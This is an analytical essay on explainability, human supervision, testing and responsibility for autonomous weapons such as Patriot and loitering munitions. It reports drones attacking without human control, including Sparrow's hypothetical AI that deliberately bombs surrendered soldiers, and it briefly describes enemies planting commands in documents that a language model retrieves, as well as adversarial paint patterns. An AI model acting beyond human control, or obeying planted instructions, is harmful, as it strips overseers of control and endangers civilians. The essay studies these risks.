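After 2003, the Army began teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. Hawley welcomes this but wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised. Explanations given in advance work best for errors that somebody has foreseen.

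Another option is to alert the supervisor only to unusual attacks. If 60 drones made six attacks a minute between them and one in ten were flagged, she would get an alert about every 100 seconds. She would then have time to read a short explanation of each flagged attack, provided the drones waited long enough. But if only 70% of the wrong attacks are flagged, the other 30% go ahead unreviewed, and people tend to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

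Whether the alert helps depends on what triggers it. An alert triggered by low confidence in the software's classification would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. Outside information might have saved it, since the pilot was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to his base, and the battery could have flagged any target following them.

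A designer can also reverse the default, so that the weapon holds fire unless the supervisor confirms the attack in time. This puts her back in the loop and protects against inattention, but the weapon may then fail to stop a real missile. The Air Force imposed something like this after the loss of the F/A-18, when it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during that war, so the rule was never tested against one.

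In 2003, Patriot's two mistaken engagements killed three people. Holding fire throughout would have saved lives overall only if the nine ballistic missiles would together have killed fewer than three. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so relying on that seems unwise. Patriot mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, but none of its 11 engagements involved a real one. Holding fire against that type alone would therefore have saved the Tornado's crew without preventing the interception of any real missile in that war. Commanders could not have known this in advance, but they could have set the default separately for each type of target. Holding fire only against anti-radiation missiles would not have saved the F/A-18's pilot, because the system had reported a ballistic missile.

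Commanders can also reduce the number of decisions that a supervisor faces. Giving her 20 drones instead of 60 cuts her work by two-thirds and leaves her time to look at what surrounds a target. Confining the weapons to a smaller area makes it less likely that friendly aircraft or civilians will be there. The planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which protect pilots even when the crew on the ground is tired. Limits like these, which people set before launch, are also a form of control.

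### Stopping a pattern of errors

These measures still leave some engagements too fast for anyone to judge. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who tried to control each shot could be overwhelmed, and their interference could let missiles through. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

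Supervision can still be worthwhile in such cases, because a person who is too slow to stop a mistake may still be able to keep it from happening again. Suppose a fault leads a group of drones to treat buses as troop carriers, and the drones would attack a vehicle every 30 seconds for 20 minutes if no one stopped them. Their supervisor can't judge each target in time. Three minutes after the first attack, troops on a nearby hill report a burning bus. If she halts the drones at once, they will have made six attacks instead of 40.

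An explanation is much more useful to her after she has stopped the drones. She can compare the recorded reasons for all six attacks and may find that the software relied on the vehicles' length each time. That would help her decide whether to end the mission or let the drones resume against tanks only. Such a pause may do little harm when drones are on the offensive, but a ship's crew that switches off its gun while missiles are approaching may be killed before it can read the explanation.

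People stopped a pattern of errors in 2003, but only on their second attempt. According to Bode and Watts, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado's loss, and the F-16's pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt. By then, commanders had evidence that Patriot was endangering friendly aircraft. Their first remedy, putting the launchers on standby, failed on 2 April because an officer misunderstood it. The Air Force's restriction then ended the shootdowns. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists later improvements to the system's radio links and its software for identifying aircraft.

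The people in charge had days to work all this out. A supervisor can stop a pattern of errors only if she learns of the first ones while there are still attacks to prevent. If the drones in the example made all 40 attacks within 80 seconds, the last would be over well before anyone reported the first burning bus.

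## What use is an explanation when nobody can intervene?

A supervisor whose drones make 40 attacks in 80 seconds is effectively out of the loop, even with a nominal veto. Some weapons have no data link or have lost it, so nobody has even a nominal veto. In those cases, people can read an explanation only before launch or after impact, so its value depends on what they can still change at those times.

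### Weapons that nobody can call back

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and crashes into it. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, gives the example of Israel's Harop, which searches for targets that meet certain criteria. Azerbaijan reportedly used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. The survey discusses the Harop alongside weapons that a person can still supervise. The Turkish Kargu-2, which uses machine learning to classify objects, may have operated without such supervision. According to the survey, a United Nations panel reported that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without any data connection to an operator, though this has not been established.

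In Ukraine, jamming can cut the radio link between a small drone and its pilot shortly before impact. One remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on her screen and the software locks on to it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) predicted that enemies would attack the link between a weapon and its overseer, so a weapon that could fight without that link would survive longer and operate over a wider range.

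Such a drone doesn't become an autonomous weapon just by losing its link. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Oimann quotes, classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected the target. The drone isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition either, because the software didn't select the target. If the drone loses that target and searches for another, it selects as well as attacks, so it meets both definitions of an autonomous weapon.

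There is little public evidence about which of these things drones in Ukraine actually do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists Russia's Lancet and Geran-2 and Ukraine's Saker Scout as deployed systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, but its data end in 2024, and it says only that the Lancet "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. The Ukrainian defence ministry's more recent count of its AI systems doesn't separate drones that find targets from drones that follow a target a pilot has marked. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge (2026), an Australian defence website, adds that both sides use AI to track troop movements and optimise drone deployment. These sources confirm that AI is widely used in the drone war, but they don't identify any particular attack in 2025 or 2026 in which a drone over Ukraine chose its own target,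 or show how often drones finished an attack after losing the link. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the two kinds of attack can look identical from the ground.

### Wood's argument

Wood argued in 2024 that explanations have no real role while an off-the-loop weapon is on its mission. His argument applies to weapons with opaque AI, because he thinks the question hardly arises for the many autonomous weapons that follow simple rules.

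1. During the mission, nobody is reviewing the weapon's decisions, so nobody can use an explanation of them.
2. Before launch, nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter. Even someone who did would not know the angle of approach, the temperature or the lighting, and any of these may affect the output.
3. An explanation given before launch would therefore have to list the factors that might matter. A full list would be too long to use, and a shortened one might omit the combination that leads to a mistake.
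4. Designers and troubleshooters can use explanations, because they have time to study the software's reasons and correct them.

He concludes that explainability is a virtue mainly in design and troubleshooting labs.

A list of what the software would do in every case could be too long for a commander to read. As a rough example, suppose a drone might meet 12 types of vehicle, from 8 angles, in 4 kinds of light and 4 kinds of weather, against 6 kinds of background. That makes 9,216 combinations, without counting camouflage or damage. At 10 seconds each, a commander would need more than 25 hours to read them all. A list of 100 entries would cover about 1% of the combinations.

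An explanation is useless during an attack that nobody can affect. Terminal guidance is only a partial exception. The pilot can check the lock while she still has a picture, and an explanation might help her notice that the software has locked on to a shadow. But suppose the link fails when the drone is 300 metres from the target and flying at 20 metres per second. In the remaining 15 seconds, a civilian car could pull up beside the target, or the software could start tracking the car instead. An explanation of the original lock would not have warned her of either.

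The claim about lists is easier to challenge, because an explanation given before launch doesn't have to go through situations one at a time.

### Finding a faulty cue before launch

Suppose developers train a drone's neural network to recognise armoured vehicles. In the training photographs, most armoured vehicles stand on dirt tracks and most civilian vehicles on paved roads, so the network learns to treat a dirt track as evidence of an armoured vehicle. It labels 96% of 1,000 test images correctly, but only two of the 1,000 show a tractor on a dirt track. If the network mistakes 30% of such tractors for armoured vehicles, there is a 49% chance (0.7²) that it will label both correctly and the problem will not show up in the test.

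Heatmaps of the same 1,000 images might show that the dirt track often influences the label as much as the vehicle does. The testers then photograph 200 tractors on dirt tracks and find that the software labels 60 of them as armoured. They can now tell the commander to keep this drone away from places where farm vehicles use dirt tracks. This short rule covers many of the combinations on the long list, and she can apply it by looking at a map.

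Wood could fairly reply that the testers, not the commander, read the heatmaps, and he accepts that explanations are valuable at that stage. But what the testers find changes where she may send the weapon, which is a decision about its use. When nobody can intervene after launch, the choice of place, time and target profile is most of the control people have left. The distinction between helping designers and helping users is therefore less sharp than Wood suggests.

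The heatmaps only suggest what to test, and establishing how much the track mattered took 200 new photographs. Testers who already suspected the problem could have taken the photographs without any heatmaps. The cue may also be missing from the test images. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that a weapon trained on varied landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, and that such failures can be hard to detect. It recommends prioritising real-world performance over interpretability, which remains poorly standardised for complex models. That seems right, and testers can still use explanations to decide where to look before using trials to decide whether the weapon is fit for use.

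The findings also have to reach the people who launch the weapon. Marijan reports that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are already straining commitments to ensure that commanders understand their AI systems, partly because forces use off-the-shelf technology. A unit that fits a commercial vision module to its drones may never see a test report.

### Explainability as a checkbox

Wood also worries that armed forces will treat explainability as a "check box" for permissible use. An official approving a weapon sees that it can produce explanations and marks the requirement as met. The army then feels less pressure to pay for months of training with that weapon, although the explanations may mean little to the soldiers who launch it. Wood points to the *Vincennes*, which killed 290 civilians when it shot down the Iranian airliner. He argues that engineers could plausibly have made the ship's combat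 system explainable, but that the disaster came from failures of teamwork between people and machines and between units.

The risk is greatest for weapons that operate off the loop. Such a weapon could meet an explainability requirement by generating a reason for every attack, even though nobody would read the reason in time to stop the attack. A better requirement would cover what faults the explanations had revealed, what limits on use followed, and whether the soldiers knew those limits. To test this knowledge, an examiner could give a drone team 20 maps and ask them to mark where the drone is unsafe to use.

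Carroll takes a more favourable view and urges armed forces to invest in explainable AI. He argues that commanders have to justify their decisions to superiors, politicians and the public, and can't do so if they don't know why a system reached its conclusion. He imagines a system that lists the movements and radio emissions behind its judgement that a vehicle is hostile. That would help someone still deciding whether to attack. The commander of an off-the-loop weapon instead has to justify launching it, which she can do by citing trials, the limits she set and what she knew about the area, even if she can't say why the weapon later chose one vehicle over another.

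### Evidence after an attack

Once the weapon has struck, investigators need to find out what happened. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, but outside investigators can't assume this, so they need records that nobody could have changed without leaving a trace.

Several works on civilian AI describe what such records should contain. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists the data a system used, the model version, the outputs for particular inputs and human operators' decisions. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) compares logs to aircraft flight recorders and adds the sources of training data and any changes to the model's parameters. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends recording rejected plans and protecting the log from tampering. The table adapts these ideas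 to a loitering munition.

| Record | Where to keep it | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, training data, test results | With the developer and the armed force | Whether anyone knew of the fault, and which other weapons share it |
| Launch order, search area, target profile, time limit | With the unit that launched it | Whether a person sent the weapon somewhere unsuitable |
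| Sensor images and readings, in order and with times | On the weapon, with copies sent during flight | What information the software had |
| Outputs, including objects it rejected | On the weapon, with copies sent during flight | When it settled on the target, and how narrowly |
| State of the data link, last commands received | On the weapon and at the control station | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack |

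Unlike an aircraft, a loitering munition is supposed to destroy itself, and its recorder will often be destroyed too. It could transmit its records first, but 20 minutes of video at 5 megabits per second would take 100 minutes to send over a link of 1 megabit per second. Ten still images of 50 kilobytes each would take only 4 seconds. The best moment to send them is when the software locks on, because jamming could prevent the drone from sending them later. Investigators would then have the images behind the original choice of target but might never learn what happened in the last few seconds.

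Suppose the drone in the earlier example kills a farmer on his tractor, and the images survive. Investigators load the same version of the software, feed it the same images in the same order, and get the same result, "armoured vehicle", with a score of 0.91. When they replace the dirt track with asphalt in a copy of the images, the score falls to 0.22. This is strong evidence that the dirt track caused the mistake, and the investigators can repeat the experiment for anyone who doubts it.

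A rationale reconstructed after the attack is weaker evidence. If the images are lost, an expert can run the software on photographs of a similar tractor and explain the result, but the weapon's own images may have been different. If the developer has updated the software since the attack, the explanation may describe a version that wasn't on the drone. Even with the right images and version, the explanation may misrepresent how the software produced its output, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that unfaithful explanations can lead to overconfidence. Without the recorded inputs, an investigator can't test the explanation by changing them and must take it on trust.

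A single image may not be enough to explain an incident, since a drone tracks objects over time and its earlier outputs can affect later ones. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions but can't reconstruct the sequence of decisions that led to an incident. It proposes a system for recording such sequences and reports that, in its own experiments, 98.6% of the evidence was traceable and the extra computation took less than a millisecond. The experiments concerned robots in general, but they suggest that computing power is a smaller obstacle than getting the record off a weapon that explodes.

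The investigators also have to make sure that nobody alters the evidence. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but it offers a civilian model. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the Act requires a company investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings about the causes. However, the Act doesn't specify which records the investigation should use or define "traceability", a term that diplomats in Geneva have disputed.

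Besides accounting for one death, an armed force with good records can identify every drone that carries the same software and withdraw them until the developer fixes the fault. It can tell the farmer's family what happened and base compensation on findings they can have checked. It can also use the records to distinguish software failures from human ones, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes for swarms of robots in disaster response. The main failure was the commander's if the test report warned against using the drone near farms and she drew her search area around one, but the testers' if they found the problem and left it out of the report.

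### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's argument is about cases where nobody is to blame even though investigators know everything that happened. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap", a term that Oimann traces to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on learning machines.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, rather than through a malfunction. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates.

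The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk when she launched the weapon, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices. The machine can't be responsible either, because we can only hold something responsible if it makes sense to punish it, and a machine can't suffer in the way punishment requires. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not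 independent enough to answer for what they do.

This argument covers fewer weapons than it is reputed to. Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a much stronger sense than the ICRC does, describing a machine that acts on its own reasons and can revise them. He writes that existing autonomous weapons remain comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. So on his account, a commander is still responsible when a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank.

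Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the argument even for more independent machines. They discuss the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that used child soldiers. They think its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings those children carried out, because the men armed them and led them into attacks. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligence, and so is giving it to a machine that isn't competent.

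Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in which nobody is to blame for some deaths. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, a standard they call its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or a driver with an overloaded truck is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, possibly nobody is. For weapons, regulators would have to set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions of use. If the standard allowed one civilian death for every 100 combatants attacked, some deaths could occur without anyone being blameworthy. The makers or users might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when a properly tested medicine harms a patient.

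Simpson and Müller think such a standard can be morally permissible on two conditions. The weapons must expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They leave open the empirical question of whether any weapon meets the first condition.

On their account, an explanation of one attack can establish only a limited amount. Suppose the standard allows a weapon to wrongly kill one civilian per 100 attacks on average, and a weapon has wrongly killed two in its first 40. A weapon that exactly met the standard would wrongly kill two or more in 40 attacks about 6% of the time, so the investigators can't yet tell whether this one falls short. They need records from many more attacks, including the ones that went well.

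In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that the idea of a machine that decides without being responsible is incoherent, and that autonomous weapons aren't morally problematic in principle. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up the objection that there would be nobody fit to punish. Punishment seems unpromising for loitering munitions, which no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Wood, in a 2024 reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, argues that in almost all cases one or more people are clearly responsible for the decision to deploy and its consequences. In later work Wood adds that limits set before launch can keep that responsibility clear. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially over how much weight to give attitudes such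 as resentment.

### Can a later explanation close the gap?

Sparrow writes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. A good log may help identify that person, but an explanation of the software gives a cause rather than a person's reasons. For example, "The network treated the dirt track as a sign of an armoured vehicle" explains why the drone hit the farmer, but it was nobody's reason for killing him.

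Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that closing a responsibility gap often requires a person in the loop who is directly responsible for the particular decision, and that she must have an explanation of the system's recommendation available to be responsible. By this standard, an explanation produced after an off-the-loop attack comes too late, because nobody made a decision about that target. Their standard may be too strict for war, where people routinely hold artillery officers responsible for shells that hit something nobody aimed at. But it shows why a commander can answer for launching the weapon but not for the target it selected.

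Oimann distinguishes between easy and hard cases. In an easy case, someone used the weapon to commit a crime, such as by programming it to attack civilians. In a hard case, the weapon caused harm although nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Before an investigation, the two can look alike, and an army can use the machine's complexity as an excuse. Investigators can use logs and explanations to expose the excuse by showing that someone ignored a warning or skipped a test. In a hard case, the same evidence would show that everyone took reasonable care, which would document the gap in responsibility but not close it.

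Explanations do more to settle who is responsible for the *next* attack. Before the farmer's death, the developers, testers and commander might all have been reasonably unaware that the software relied on dirt tracks. Once the investigators report it, anyone who launches the same version over farmland knows the risk, and on Simpson and Müller's account a second such death would be due to negligence. An army that keeps no logs may never learn of the risk and so could avoid that blame, which is a good reason to treat the failure to keep logs as negligence too.

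## Can a weapon be predictable without being explainable?

Finding out why a drone killed a farmer may prevent a second death, but an army would rather know what a weapon will do before the first. People can learn this by testing the weapon many times, by training alongside it until they recognise how it usually behaves, or by understanding the mechanism that turns its inputs into actions. Only the last requires an explanation, so a weapon can be predictable without being explainable, at least in conditions like those in which people have already seen it work. The difficulty is knowing how well each kind of knowledge applies in other conditions.

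Wood argues that a soldier can use a simple weapon ethically and legally if they know when it will work and when it won't, even if they don't know why. With opaque AI, it is much harder to find out when the weapon will fail.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone never attacks the wrong vehicle in 300 realistic trials with a mixture of military and civilian vehicles. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a drone that fails once in every 1,000 engagements has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

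To find out which failure rates the record rules out, let p be the chance of failure in each trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

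p ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that finding no harm doesn't prove a treatment is harmless. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the drone's testers recorded only which vehicle it hit, they would miss a trial in which it locked on to a bus and then happened to switch to a tank.

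The 300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the commander can't tell that from the trials. If it is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent engagements is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.1%, and testers would need about 2,900 clean trials to support a claim that the drone meets it.

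A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the fault, they have made a new version, and strictly speaking the testers have to start counting again. Repeated retesting also makes it more likely that an unreliable version will pass by chance. Suppose developers produce ten versions, each with a 4% failure rate, and each goes through 100 trials. Any one version has less than a 2% chance of a clean record, but there is a 16% chance that at least one of the ten will have one. An army that buys that version will wrongly believe its failure rate is below 3%. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns of a related danger, that developers who keep adjusting a weapon to do well at one test site may end up fitting it to that site.

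### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The rule of three assumes that engagements in war are like random draws from the test conditions, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for AI agents. It infers most of the problems from how the systems and tests work instead of measuring them. It covers command software that pursues goals over many steps, not the software that guides a weapon to its target, but several of the assumptions matter for drones too.

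A change in conditions is the simplest way for the calculation to go wrong. Suppose the drone fails in 0.2% of engagements in clear weather and 8% in snow, and all 300 trials took place in clear weather. The drone had a 55% chance of completing those trials without a failure. If 40% of the engagements in a winter campaign take place in snow, the overall failure rate is (0.6 × 0.2%) + (0.4 × 8%), or about 3.3%, which is more than three times the supposed upper bound.

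Testing every condition separately would solve this in principle, but 300 trials for each of the 9,216 combinations of vehicle, angle, light, weather and background in the earlier example would total nearly 2.8 million. Simulation makes trials cheaper, but someone then has to show that simulated snow causes the same software errors as real snow.

Testers usually save effort by grouping situations they expect to produce the same kind of behaviour and testing a few from each group. Richard and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Planning software proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and it also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers might put both proposals in a group called "reassign a unit" and examine only the harmless one.

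Enemies make the problem worse because they look for the conditions in which a weapon fails. Puscas's *AI and International Security* distinguishes unintended failures from deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts. Suppose a paint pattern makes the drone mistake an empty lorry for a rocket launcher, and would appear in one random trial in 10,000. A set of 300 trials would have only a 3% chance of including it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on 20 lorries and park them in a town. Testers can ask a team to try to fool the drone, but they can't infer from a month of failed attempts how often the drone would fail against an enemy who has a year.

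Command software can also be deceived in another way. Richard and colleagues point out that a language model may treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction, so an enemy could plant commands in documents the software is likely to retrieve. Checking a document's format would not reveal these commands.

If a system learns in use, an accurate test result can go out of date. Armies can freeze the software and retest it after each declared change, but Richard and colleagues note that an agent with a lasting memory may start to behave differently although nobody has changed the model or declared a new version. They suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires, and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. A drone's approval, for example, might lapse after 60 days or when its unit moves to a new region. A simpler remedy is to prevent the drone from learning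 in the field.

Identical copies of a weapon also tend to fail together. Suppose 50 drones run the same software and each has a 1% chance of failure. If their failures are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one fails, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance that ten or more do. If they fail only in a certain kind of fog and all fly together, there is a 1% chance that they meet it and all 50 fail. The average number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, but a commander should worry far more about the second.

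The same dependence can make a test record look stronger than it is. Suppose testers ran their 300 trials over ten days, and failures depend entirely on the day's weather. They have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%.

These problems limit what a test record can support, but they don't make it worthless. Richard and colleagues conclude that the public evidence does not support broad claims about how these systems will behave, though narrower claims may become supportable as methods mature. For example, an army might claim that its drone fails in fewer than 1% of daytime attacks on tanks in open desert. If it can trust the trials behind that claim, it must then use the drone only under those conditions.

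### Who does the testing

The Pentagon has been developing procedures for this kind of testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many of them. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing from the research organisation MITRE, urges the department to treat testing as a process that starts early in a system's life instead of a single event.

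That would take more testing, but the Pentagon's independent testing office, which checks it, has lost staff. GAO (2026), the US Congress's auditor, found that cuts since May 2025 limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts and reports that some remaining officers oversee weapons outside their expertise. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track into service, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These figures cover weapons of all kinds, but thin oversight is likely to affect autonomous ones more than most because their test results need more interpretation.

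### Knowing a weapon as a handler knows a dog

Wood thinks the predictability of an opaque system depends in large part on a particular person's experience with it, whereas test results are the same for every reader. He proposes that armies treat the people who use such systems as "handlers" rather than "users", each responsible for one system or a small linked group. Ideally, the handler and the system would train together. Like the handler of a combat dog, the system's handler would learn when it is likely to misbehave and should be kept out of the fight.

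Wood illustrates this with his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing in the hope of food and sniffing because Buddy knows that food is near. When Buddy knows that food is near, Wood must put him on the lead at once, since some human food is poisonous to dogs. He could tell a stranger that the sniffing gets "faster and more frantic", but the stranger wouldn't know what was normal for Buddy. An animal psychologist might be worse than Wood at predicting Buddy's behaviour, even if they could explain it better.

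A drone's handler could learn comparable signs. She might notice that it circles longer before it attacks a doubtful target, which she could not learn from a failure rate. But her experience is also a sample. If she watches ten practice attacks a day for 120 days, or 1,200 in all, and a certain failure happens once in 2,000 attacks on average, there is a 55% chance that she will never have seen it.

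The operator's knowledge may also extend less well to new situations than a dog handler's. Wood accepts that animals and machines differ in many ways but thinks the similarities matter more here. Some of the differences seem more serious than he allows. People and dogs share a long evolutionary history as mammals, and people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live and work with them. If a dog has never met a helicopter, its handler can guess that the noise will frighten it, because loud noises frighten her too. The operator has no such basis for guessing what a neural network will do.

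*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* notes that an AI system's performance can drop rapidly because of changes a person would expect to be irrelevant. For example, a handler might never think to ask whether her drone treats dirt tracks as a sign of tanks. A dog often looks distracted before it misbehaves, but a drone may fly towards a tractor exactly as it would towards a tank.

A dog changes gradually, in front of its handler, but a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, in ways that its operator discovers only when it acts. The army could reduce this risk by running recordings of all 1,200 practice attacks through the new version and showing her every case in which the two versions behave differently. She would then know how the drone's behaviour had changed, at least in situations she had already seen.

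An army that launches 5,000 drones can't give each its own handler, and a loitering munition destroys itself in its first real attack. But identical drones behave alike, so a handler can learn from copies and pool her observations with those of hundreds of colleagues. Dog handlers can't do this, because another dog of the same breed may behave quite differently.

Wood argues from analogy and everyday experience, and doesn't measure how well handlers predict AI systems. An army could test this by pausing recordings of 100 drone flights just before the drone acts and asking people what it will do next. It could compare handlers with newcomers and with engineers who have explanations of the software. Half of the recordings should come from places where none of the handlers had trained. If the handlers did much better than the others in familiar places but not in new ones, familiarity would be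 a good reason to trust their predictions only in the familiar places.

Operators also have to see the system's mistakes in training. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained with their system, but the Army had taught them to trust it. Wood leaves out weapons that learn in use, because learning can make them much harder to predict. A handler who works with such a weapon every day might notice gradual changes sooner than a tester who sees it once a year, but only if she sees enough of its decisions.

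### What the mechanism can reveal

For a simple weapon, knowing the mechanism is the best way to predict how it will behave in untested conditions. Suppose a ship's gun engages any object that flies faster than 250 metres per second on a heading within 10 degrees of the ship. Anyone who knows this rule can predict, without a trial, that the gun will fire at a friendly jet flying at 260 metres per second on that heading. The prediction fails only if something outside the rule goes wrong, such as radio interference that makes the radar show an object that isn't there.

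Partly knowing how a large neural network works might also help. The invented dirt-track example showed how heatmaps could lead testers to a failure their trials had missed, but not how often this happens.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether understanding how a language model solves a task helps to predict its mistakes when conditions change. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Earlier research had identified intermediate results that the model computes before answering, and where in the network they appear. Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. This should have made no difference, but the model's accuracy fell from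 96% to 91%.

To predict which answers were wrong, the researchers took the model's intermediate result for a new question and inserted it into the model while it processed old questions that it had answered correctly. If this consistently produced the answer that the model had given to the new question, the model had probably used its usual mechanism for that question, so its answer was more likely to be right. The researchers compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a "probe", a simple classifier that had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity, without any knowledge of the mechanism.

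The table gives results for the price task and for a task in which the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. Each score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Prices in dollars | Prices in lira | Familiar names | Names in another language |
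|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Known mechanism | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on dollar prices but not much better than guessing on lira prices. The method based on the mechanism lost much less of its accuracy, and it was the best in eight of the ten tests with changed conditions. An army that chose a warning system because it worked well on the test range could similarly end up with one that works poorly in other conditions.

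The method worked less well when the researchers had only a rough idea of the mechanism. On exam questions from many subjects, it scored 0.785 even in familiar conditions, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. The good result for lira also depended on knowing which part of the output contained the answer. A simpler version that used only the first few tokens scored 0.624. For a drone that has learned to recognise vehicles in all kinds of scenery, the task is probably closer to the exam questions than to the price task, although the study didn't test any image-recognition systems.

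The method also requires the new question before it can be used to check the answer. On a drone, it could trigger a warning during an attack, but a commander couldn't use it before launch to learn which valleys to avoid. The warning might still be useful when nobody can intervene, because designers could make the drone hold fire whenever its usual mechanism isn't at work. The check requires many extra passes through the network, which may be too much for a small drone's computer. The check would also need its own trials, including some against people trying to fool it.

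A weapon whose mechanism works perfectly can still attack the wrong people if the world changes. Huang and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the answer, so the right answer still followed from the same calculation. But suppose a drone recognises the pickup trucks that a militia uses, and civilians fleeing the area begin to drive the same model. The drone will recognise the trucks as reliably as before and attack civilians. People who know what is happening on the roads can predict this, but studying the network won't reveal it.

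### Choosing which tests to run

Partial knowledge of a mechanism can greatly improve testers' chances of finding a rare fault. Suppose a drone fails 30% of the time under a condition that occurs in one engagement in 200. If testers can run 300 trials and choose them all at random, they have only a 36% chance of seeing this failure even once.

Suppose testers use heatmaps and handlers' hunches to identify ten suspicious conditions, nine of which are harmless. Running 20 trials in each condition takes 200 trials and gives the testers a 99.9% chance of seeing the real fault. Explanations that are usually wrong can therefore still be useful, because checking a false lead takes only 20 trials.

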